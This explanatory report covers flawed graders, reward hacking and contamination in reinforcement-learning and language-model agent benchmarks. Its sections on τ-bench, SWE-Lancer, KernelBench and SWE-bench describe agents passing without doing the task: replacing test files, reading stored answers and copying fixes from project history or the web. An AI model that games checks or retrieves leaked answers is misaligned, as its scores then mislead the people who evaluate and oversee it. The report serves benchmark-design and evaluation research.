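Detailed questions made the verdicts more informative. GoUp created waterfalls nearly as reliably as people did, but judges rated it much lower for its choice of location and its final picture, differences that a check for flowing water would have missed. But a single question can reward the wrong behaviour. Milani and colleagues warn that the random agent can score well for causing the least harm to the village, presumably because it achieves so little.

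### Can agents fool human judges?

Shah expected human evaluation to avoid the Hopper problem, and the argument is convincing for that case. Anyone watching would notice a robot that never moves, or a racing boat that circles a lagoon. People can also penalise a fault that nobody thought to mention in the instructions.

However, judges see only what the video shows. Krakovna and colleagues' article on specification gaming describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to hold the object. In Minecraft the agent also controls the camera, because judges see the game from its point of view. An agent could hide a missing wall by never looking at it, which is probably one reason the house instructions ask for a tour. Damage to the village can also happen out of view.

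Shah and colleagues accept that judges may give too much weight to unimportant features. They don't consider this a major problem for the competition, because participants should try to please the judges, whatever the organisers care about. This makes the contest fair, but it also means that exploiting the judges' biases doesn't count as reward hacking. It would count outside the contest, where the judges' verdict is only a proxy for what somebody wants.

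BASALT also provides little evidence about how judges cope with an agent trained to please them, because none of the leading agents learned from the judges' verdicts. Training on those verdicts would have been expensive. A run of 200 million steps on the waterfall task, as in Procgen's hard mode, would produce about 33,000 full-length episodes. Comparing them in pairs, with each episode judged only once, would take roughly 1,400 hours and cost about $80,000 at the 2022 rates.

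Researchers therefore often replace human judges during training or testing. *B-Pref* (2021) simulates judges, including some of their mistakes, because real people are too slow for quick tests of new algorithms. A team can also train a model on a limited number of human judgments and use its predictions as the reward. This takes much less human labor, but the reward is again a program, and an agent can exploit any errors in it. Milani and colleagues still require human judges for the final BASALT evaluation.

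### Human comparison for language model agents

Developers of language models similarly use human comparisons to train reward models and evaluate finished systems, while programs or other models grade most of the work during training. GDPval, a benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025, covers professional work such as legal documents and spreadsheets. Experts compare a model's work with an experienced professional's, without knowing which is which. OpenAI also built an automated grader but considered it less reliable than the experts. In 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis was running GDPval tasks with agents that could use a computer. It had a language model choose the better result in each pair, then turned those choices into ratings much as BASALT had done with human judgments.

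## Broken graders and silent faults in language model environments

Environments for language models have kept much of Gym's software design. OpenEnv, an open-source library coordinated by Hugging Face, Meta's PyTorch team and several other organisations, gives every environment commands to reset it, take a step and return its current state. According to Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026), each environment runs as a server in its own container, so any training program that can send these commands can use it.

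OpenEnv includes the Atari games. Its documentation, *Atari Environment*, lists a default frame skip of four and a default sticky-action probability of zero. The games are therefore deterministic unless the user changes that probability, whereas Gymnasium's v5 versions have a 25% chance of repeating the previous action. OpenEnv also reports the end of an episode with a single "done" flag, which has the same ambiguity as early Gym's.

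In most newer environments, the actions are text and tool calls, and the reward comes from a separate grader. Hugging Face calls OpenEnv "a protocol layer, not a reward framework" and leaves scoring to other libraries, such as Prime Intellect's verifiers. In *The Training Grounds*, the blogger leehanchung contrasts Atari's unambiguous score with the difficulty of judging a research report. CoastRunners showed that an unambiguous score can still reward the wrong behaviour, and a separate grader can also be wrong about what the agent did.

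Designers can still add randomness. Step-DeepResearch's developers made 5–10% of the research agent's tool calls fail during training, and leehanchung reports that the agent then coped better with unreliable tools. Like sticky actions, these failures force an agent to react to what happens instead of assuming that every action works.

### Agents that pass without doing the task

A simple way to test a grader is to run an agent that can't have the skill being graded. Examples include the Humanoid that scores nearly 5,000 by standing still and the blind agents whose scores set the bottom of Procgen's scale. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) applied the same idea to language models.

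In τ-bench, an agent handles customers' requests by changing a company's database. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer requests something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the database unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent based on GPT-4o.

On a scale like Procgen's, where the trivial agent scores 0 and a perfect agent scores 1, the GPT-4o agent gets

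(35 − 38) / (100 − 38) ≈ −0.05

It may still have had some skill. It could have completed anywhere from none of the possible tasks, if it passed only impossible ones, to 35 of every 62 (56%), if it wrongly granted every impossible request. The overall score can't distinguish these cases, so possible and impossible tasks need separate scores.

Zhu and colleagues studied 17 popular benchmarks and wrote a checklist based on two conditions. An agent should be able to complete a task only if it has the skill that the benchmark is meant to measure, and the grader should accept the result only if the agent has completed the task. They then applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven violated the first condition, seven violated the second, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. These are some of the faults they measured:

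| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline tasks | An agent passes by doing nothing, or passes slightly more tasks by also printing the whole database | 38% or 40% without any skill |
| SWE-Lancer (paid programming jobs) | The agent can replace the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | Tests vary the input numbers but not their arrangement | About 31 points too high |
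| WebArena | The grader ignores irrelevant text, and a model acting as judge accepts some empty answers | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
| OSWorld, Chrome tasks | Changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

These effects are not equally well established. The SWE-Lancer figure shows what an agent could do, not what models had done in earlier tests. The OSWorld figure is probably an upper limit, because it equals the share of broken tasks (13 of 46, or 28%) and is right only if the agent would have completed all of them after a repair.

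KernelBench shows how a test can run many times and still check very little. Suppose the correct program replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. If all the test inputs are negative, a program that always returns zero passes every time. KernelBench also did not clear the correct answers from GPU memory, and some agents' code could read them. Lunar Lander in Gym had a similar fault because its resets were incomplete.

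Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Its grader counted one kind of attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, even if the database had never executed it. This inflated scores by 32.5 points. Agents also kept passing one type of attack, so the researchers suspected a shortcut and found a second fault. Unusually high scores on a hard task, or low scores on an easy one, are a good reason to inspect the grader.

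### Tests that reject correct repairs

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the code from before the repair. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and the rest of the program still works. The programmers who originally repaired the bugs wrote most of the new tests to check their own solutions.

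In 2024 OpenAI had experts review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. It later audited 138 of the 500, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited tasks had serious faults, although three experts had reviewed each of them in 2024.

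In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that weren't in the bug report. One test required a function named get_annotation, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that weren't in the task description. For example, one programmer had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests covered all three, but the task described only one.

The audit found about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that 5–10% of the tasks were flawed. OpenAI's count is more likely too low than too high, because it left out the tasks that o3 solved consistently, some of which may have tests that are too easy. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best model had already reached 80.9%, so there was little room to measure progress.

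OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because models had seen some of the solutions in training, and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. It then audited SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. A program flagged 286 of them as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while software engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken. Neither group reviewed the other 445 tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

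The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes only the sound tasks can score at most 70%, so the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete repair passes.

Even a repair that passes good tests may not be usable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked project maintainers to review repairs that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The repairs came from five models released between 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. METR also notes that the models, unlike a human programmer, had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

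### Corrected releases and shared harnesses

Correcting a benchmark makes scores from before and after the change hard to compare, as with corrected Gym environments. OSWorld's maintainers gave their July 2025 revision a new name, OSWorld-Verified, to distinguish it from the original, but they have kept editing tasks since.

A score can also change when the tasks stay the same. Earlier research that Zhu and colleagues cite found that rate limits on WebArena's websites prevented some agents from completing their tasks. Such limits would affect fast agents more than slow ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend that a benchmark stop the test when a service fails, so that the failure doesn't count against the agent.

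Harnesses cause larger differences, as the two ARC-AGI-3 setups showed. SWE-bench therefore has a separate leaderboard, Bash Only, on which every model uses the same minimal program and a plain command line. Each entry's version number records small changes to the setup. Bash Only has the same strengths and limits as ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness.

### Training on tokens the model did not produce

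Some faults leave the grader's verdict intact and alter what the model learns. A language model reads and writes tokens, numbered pieces of text, and the same word can often be split into tokens in several ways. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, from the developers of a popular program for running models, describes what can go wrong when a model uses tools:

1. The model writes the word "HAVING" as two tokens, H and AVING.
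2. The harness converts the tokens to text to check whether the model has called a tool.
3. The harness runs the tool, adds the result and stores the conversation as text.
4. The trainer converts the text back into tokens, but its standard rules split the word into HAV and ING.
5. The trainer adjusts the probabilities of HAV and ING, which the model never chose.

The text and the reward are both correct, so nothing looks wrong. Gou and Lu's proposed step ledger would detect this fault only if it recorded token numbers as well as text.

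The error can be large for the tokens it affects. Algorithms such as PPO compare a token's probability under the current policy with its probability when the model produced it. The ratio should be 1 if the policy hasn't changed. Suppose the model had given H a probability of 0.02 and then AVING 0.5, and would have given HAV 0.6 and then ING 0.9. If the trainer compares the new tokens with the recorded probabilities, the ratios are

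0.6 / 0.02 = 30 and 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8

These ratios suggest a drastic change in a policy that hasn't changed. *Miles v0.1* (2026), which describes a training system, says the update then refers to "a trajectory that never occurred". The trainer can bring the ratios back to 1 by recalculating the old probabilities for HAV and ING, but it still trains the model on the wrong tokens.

Tool calls add other ways for the tokens to change. The harness may alter the spacing when it converts a call into a data structure and back. It may also correct a mistake in the call, and then training can't discourage the mistake. The template that formats the conversation can also change the tokens. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) tested the templates of 19 model families and found that one, Qwen3's, changed an earlier part of the conversation when a tool result followed it. In the documentation for its environment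 library, NeMo Gym, NVIDIA lists re-tokenisation as one of three causes of mismatches between generation and training.

The remedy is to keep the original token IDs and never convert the model's text back into tokens. LMSYS (2026) calls this "token-in-token-out". vLLM 0.10.2 and later can return the token IDs along with the text.

Restoring the original tokens afterwards corrects only the first turn. If the model generated H and AVING in that turn but the harness passed it HAV and ING at the start of the second, the model generated its second turn from HAV and ING. A trainer that puts H and AVING back therefore pairs the second turn with a history that the model never received. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) warns about this kind of mismatch in stitched conversations.

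Keeping the tokens also doesn't help when a harness replaces old messages with a summary. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last summary as context and training only on what the model wrote afterwards. In a long task, that may leave a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

It is unclear how much damage re-tokenisation usually does. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) deliberately split about one token in 25 into two while training a small model on three-digit addition. This changed the update 56% as much as using a completely different batch of answers did. The changes tended to point in the same direction from batch to batch, so they could add up during training.

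However, when Dong and Qin converted ordinary model outputs to text and back, at most 0.08% of the tokens changed. They also trained models on school maths problems with a tenth of the tokens split. The models trained on the original tokens ended with higher accuracy in 14 of 18 pairs, but the average difference could have been due to chance.

*AT²PO* (2026) reports a clearer benefit from keeping the original tokens, which made training stable for a 4-billion-parameter model learning to answer questions with a search tool. This is compatible with Dong and Qin's result, because their test involved no tools. Changes to tool calls and templates may matter more in practice than changes to words like "HAVING".

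### Answers left in the sandbox

SWE-bench's sandboxes also contained each project's change history. In some, this history included changes made after the bug report, so the fix the model was supposed to write was already on the disk. The maintainers have since removed the later history from the sandbox images (the saved copies from which each test starts), and they did further cleaning in early 2026. Anyone still using older images is running a different version of the test.

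In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often agents look up such answers. Jain works at Cursor, which makes a programming tool and its own models. Cursor's images were older than the maintainers' repair. A second AI agent read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro and found that the model got the repair from the public web in 57% of them and from the project's history in 9%. The model retrieved 63% of its successful repairs in these ways.

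Jain then removed the history and blocked almost all internet access, and the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Bugs whose repairs the model had looked up accounted for about 55 points of the original score (63% of 87.1), but the score fell by only 14 points, so the model could apparently have solved about three quarters of them without looking up the repairs. This estimate is rough because blocking the internet also prevents legitimate research.

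Comparisons between models change too. This table shows some of Jain's results on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, in percent:

| Model and effort setting | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum | 76.3 | 76.1 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, maximum | 84.8 | 80.5 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 91.2 | 82.0 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 79.0 | 75.2 | 3.8 |
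| GPT-5.5, extra high | 77.8 | 74.4 | 3.4 |
| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 79.2 | 71.6 | 7.5 |

The score rose by about 15 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 with the standard harness, but by only 6 with the strict one. Most of the apparent progress on this benchmark therefore depended on access to the history and the web.

The comparison with Atari and MuJoCo fails here because a language model doesn't have to rely on random search to find a fault. Random changes to a network were enough to find the Q\*bert bug, but random search would almost never find a repair in a project's history, because typing random characters would produce a particular 20-character command less than once in 10³⁹ attempts. A language model has already learned what such commands do and can infer when one might be useful.

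A language model agent can also infer from a fault in its environment that an answer exists. In one task, an agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019 using a copy of the program already installed in the sandbox. The bug did not appear because the copy dated from after the fix. The agent concluded that someone had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix. The mismatched program gave it a clue about the test, whereas an Atari agent would only have been confused.

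A model's ability only partly explains how often it looks up answers. GPT-5.5's score fell slightly less than GPT-5.4's under the strict harness, so newer models don't always look up more answers. Jain also found that agents tried to look up answers more often when their instructions told them to keep working without stopping. If the same leak existed in a training environment, every successful lookup would earn a reward, and the model would learn to search for answers first.

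A sealed sandbox prevents an agent from consulting the project's history and the web, as programmers normally do. Jain therefore prefers tasks from private projects, where an agent can use its usual tools without finding a published fix.

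## Memorised answers and generated tasks in language model training

A language model can know the answers to a test before it enters any environment. Developers pretrain models on text from the internet, which often includes published test questions and their solutions, a problem researchers call contamination. A contaminated model resembles the Brute, the program that replayed stored action sequences in Atari, because both can score well without the skill the test should measure. But the Brute had to collect its sequences by playing, and a little randomness in the game made them useless. If a model has already read the solution to a fixed question, evaluators need to test it on a different question.

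### Random rewards that raised maths scores

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each of the model's answers and returns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. A common algorithm, GRPO, has the model write a group of answers to each question and scores each one against the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the rewards are coin flips, the advantages average zero for both right and wrong answers, so one would expect the model to learn nothing.

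*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this and other poor rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths model from Alibaba's Qwen family. The model initially solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
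| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box, as the instructions required | 13.8 |

Models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, gained little from the random and wrong rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the effect to a habit the model already had. It wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run the code and had to make up the output. It was right 61% of the time with code and 28% without. Random rewards eventually raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, the overall score would have become

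0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 ≈ 59.5

This is about 10 points above the start, or roughly half of the gain from random rewards.

The model's score also rose by 15 points without any training when the researchers made it begin each solution with "Let's solve this using Python". In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post about the same project, an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points. The starting score of 49.4% therefore understated what the model could already do. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to several claims about reinforcement learning for this reason, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model when that model is given a good prompt.

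### Memory or habit?

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, offer the simpler explanation that the model had already seen the test problems. They showed models the first 60% of each problem and counted how often a model completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
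| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MinervaMath | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Qwen model also gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the unfinished MATH-500 problems. This is strong evidence of contamination, since nobody can reliably answer a question without its ending. The results from Shao and colleagues are consistent with this. Random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training cutoff, the spurious and weak rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

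Wu and colleagues then wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, which builds arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from random numbers. The answers often have long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, so they gave partial credit:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(relative error, 1)

Here the relative error is the error divided by the size of the true answer, so an answer of 8,596 still earns about 0.5 when the true answer is 8,586.

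The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 RandomCalculation problems of five or ten steps and tested it on 300 others. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily until it beat the best of 16 attempts by the original model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its performance. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from memory. However, the two benchmarks differ in more than whether the model could have memorised the answers. RandomCalculation tests long arithmetic, while many MATH-500 problems mainly require choosing a method, so a habit might help on one and not the other.

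Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced the retrieval of memorised answers to a few of the network's middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling certain signals there. The newer Qwen3-8B also completed test problems from memory. But the study counts any question that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards as leaked, which assumes part of the conclusion. It also reports some of the largest gains on MinervaMath, where Wu and colleagues found that the Qwen model could complete almost no problems. A model may remember a solution without remembering the wording of the question, but this result fits better with a change in the model's habits than with memorised answers.

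Two replies argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains from random rewards in a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs. This is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, both the original Llama model and the stronger model showed contamination on MATH-500.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) make a better case in *Probe with Participation Trophies* by using newly generated arithmetic problems. They trained OLMo-2 with random rewards, starting from different stages of its original training. At one stage, its average score rose by 26.8 points from 13.5%, and four of eight runs reached at least 59%. The average change varied erratically across twelve neighbouring stages, from −11.8 to +26.8 points. In another experiment, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. The best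 run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run passed 23% without it. Such training can't teach the model any answers, so it must be changing how the model uses what it already knows.

It is less clear why random rewards would favour what a model already tends to write. Shao and colleagues point to a rule in GRPO that limits how much a single update can raise a token's probability, usually to 1.2 times its old value. A token with a probability of 0.5 can rise only to 0.6, but a token at 0.85 has a limit of 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability, so the rule doesn't restrict it. Over many random updates, this would favour the tokens the model already tended to produce. But Chen and colleagues found that the rule affected at most 0.2% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and that the model often improved with the rule switched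 off. When Shao and colleagues switched it off, the gain disappeared, though with other random seeds the score could rise or fall by chance.

Whichever explanation is right, a higher score on a familiar test is poor evidence that the model learned anything from the reward. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including a run with spurious rewards as a control. This control has the same purpose as the do-nothing agent in τ-bench.

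### Reasoning Gym: a level generator for language models

The direct remedy for contamination is to use fresh questions, which procedural generation can supply. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of more than 100 task generators in subjects such as algebra, logic and games. Each generator has adjustable difficulty and a program that checks answers.

One generator produces tasks in which the model must spell a word backwards, and the length of the word sets the difficulty. Suppose the length is six and seed 7 selects "garden". The generator writes the question and stores the answer, "nedrag". The checker compares the model's reply with the stored answer, and a correct reply earns 1 point, plus up to 0.2 for proper formatting. Seed 8 would give another word, but other researchers can reproduce the test by using seed 7, which would select "garden"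 again.

The difficulty setting also allows a curriculum. Stojanovski and colleagues started a small Qwen model on three-letter words and made the words longer whenever its success rate passed 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster than a model trained on all lengths at once, and did better even on the longest words.

They also tested whether training on one kind of task helped with others. The Qwen model here was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and the Llama model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

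| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Algorithmic tasks | Algebra | 23.8 | 52.9 |
| Qwen | Algorithmic tasks | Geometry | 0.8 | 23.2 |
| Qwen | Games | Algebra | 23.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen | Algebra | ARC puzzles | 6.5 | 4.2 |
| Qwen | Generated maths tasks | MATH | 48.5 | 58.2 |
| Llama | Generated maths tasks | MATH | 45.1 | 46.2 |

These tests are stricter than Procgen's, whose test levels come from the same generator as the training levels. In another experiment, the researchers held out one task from each of five categories and trained on other tasks from the same category. Scores on the held-out tasks rose by 2 to 11.7 points, but each test had only 50 problems, so 2 points is a single problem.

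The gains on MATH call for more caution, because some of Qwen's 9.7-point gain may come from better use of knowledge it already had. Llama gained only 1.1 points, although it trained for longer, and both models gained just 0.5 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Qwen2.5 is also the family that improves with random rewards, and the MATH-500 problems come from MATH. A run with random rewards on the same generated tasks would help to settle whether prior knowledge explains part of the gain, but the paper doesn't report one.

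Later projects generate larger tasks. *RLVE* (2025) provides 400 environments, and in many of them a model has to work through a problem that a program could solve instantly, such as sorting a list. The aim is to teach the reasoning, which a model could skip if it were able to run code. *DiscoGen* (2026) generates machine-learning research tasks.

*Endless Terminals* (2026) automates the whole process for command-line work. A pipeline writes a task description, builds a container with the starting files, writes tests for the finished state, and keeps the task only if a capable model can solve it. Training with PPO raised Qwen-2.5-7B from 10.7% to 53.3% on held-out tasks. These tasks came from the same pipeline, so the result is comparable to a good score on new CoinRun levels. The paper also reports improvements on benchmarks written by people, which are better evidence of a general skill.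 The final filter limits the training set to tasks that the capable model can already solve.

### Guessable answers and fixed templates

Generated questions prevent a model from memorising individual answers, but the generator can still follow a pattern, as CoinRun's did by putting the coin at the end of every level.

The simplest pattern is that one answer is correct more often than the others. If the task is to say whether a random number from 1 to 1,000 is prime, a model that always answers "no" scores 83%, because only 168 of these numbers are prime. Choosing primes half of the time would cut that score to 50%. But nearly all primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and most other numbers don't, so a model that uses only the last digit would still score 85%.

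Stojanovski and colleagues try to avoid this by designing tasks with many possible answers. That makes blind guessing useless, but a fixed template can still give the method away. Take this one:

"Anna has 14 apples. She gives 3 to Ben and then buys 5 more. How many does she have?"

The generator changes the names and the numbers, choosing the second and third numbers at random from 1 to 5. A model can get every question right by computing "first number minus second plus third", without understanding what giving or buying means. Testing it on new names and numbers would never reveal this. Suppose instead that Anna starts with 14 apples, buys 5 and then gives 3 away. The answer is still 16, but the model's rule gives 14 − 5 + 3 = 12. On questions in this order, the rule works only when the second and third numbers are equal, so the score falls from 100% to 20%.

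GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark, used templates to vary the names and numbers in school maths problems. This is a good way to detect a model that has stored the answers, but it is weaker at detecting one that has learned the template. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B still answered correctly when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which stored answers can't explain. But when they told the same problem as a different story, the model stopped using code, which it relied on for much of its accuracy.

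Reasoning Gym's generators have settings for a question's difficulty, structure and style, but these help only with the kinds of variation the designer thought to include. Testing on a held-out family of tasks is a stronger check, because a shortcut that works for one template is unlikely to work for a different kind of problem.

### Is there an equivalent of sticky actions?

Sticky actions disrupt memorised sequences while leaving the game almost as easy for an agent that watches the screen. Shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions similarly disrupts memorised answers while leaving the questions almost as easy for a model that reads them, as seen in the models that had learned to choose option A. For agents that use tools, researchers have changed the instructions, the tools and the information the tools return.

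In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered one of four parts of each task: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier work or the descriptions of the tools. They either removed information, added irrelevant information or introduced an error, which gives 12 kinds of change. They applied every kind to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks, APEX-Agents (professional work) and Toolathlon (everyday software), and tested ten models. The table shows some of the scores before and after the changes.

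| Model | APEX-Agents | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.5 → 80.6 | 34.0 → 29.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 → 68.2 | 32.0 → 28.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 → 80.3 | 32.0 → 24.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 → 47.0 | 28.0 → 21.4 |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 32.0 → 23.0 |
| Average of all ten | 70.3 → 55.0 | 25.0 → 18.4 |

On average, the models lost 22% of their original score on APEX-Agents and 26% on Toolathlon. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the highest score on the unaltered APEX-Agents tasks but lost almost half of it, so its original score would have been a poor guide to its reliability. Each benchmark had only 25 tasks, so one task is worth about four points and small differences between models mean little.

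These changes are also less neutral than sticky actions, because when information is missing, the agent may have the extra task of noticing the gap and asking the user about it. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request reduced performance far more than any other change. Part of that drop therefore reflects whether agents ask questions, which is a useful skill but different from coping with a reworded instruction.

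False tool descriptions test more directly whether an agent pays attention to results. In a closer study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, rewriting a tool's description did about four times as much damage as adding or removing a tool. Xu and colleagues explain that a missing tool causes an error message, while a misdescribed tool still runs without warning. They also read 30 failures by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that it rarely questioned the altered information.

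*ToolRobustBench* (2026) also found sharp drops, especially when it altered what the tools returned. It covers 15,456 altered cases and shows that the combined effect of two changes can't be predicted from the more damaging one alone.

Most of this work concerns testing. Some developers add disturbances during training, such as the tool failures in Step-DeepResearch. Reasoning Gym can also vary the wording of its questions. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) combines a test of 22 kinds of disturbance with a training recipe based on domain randomisation, which varies friction and mass for simulated robots. But there is no shared default comparable to Atari's 25% probability of repeating the previous action.

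A test's settings may also be unsuitable for training. To compare models fairly, *AgentRobustBench* makes the first tool call fail in every test of tool errors. If a training environment did the same, an agent could learn to make a throwaway first call and then do the task as usual. Sticky actions avoid this because the agent cannot predict which of its actions the environment will repeat.
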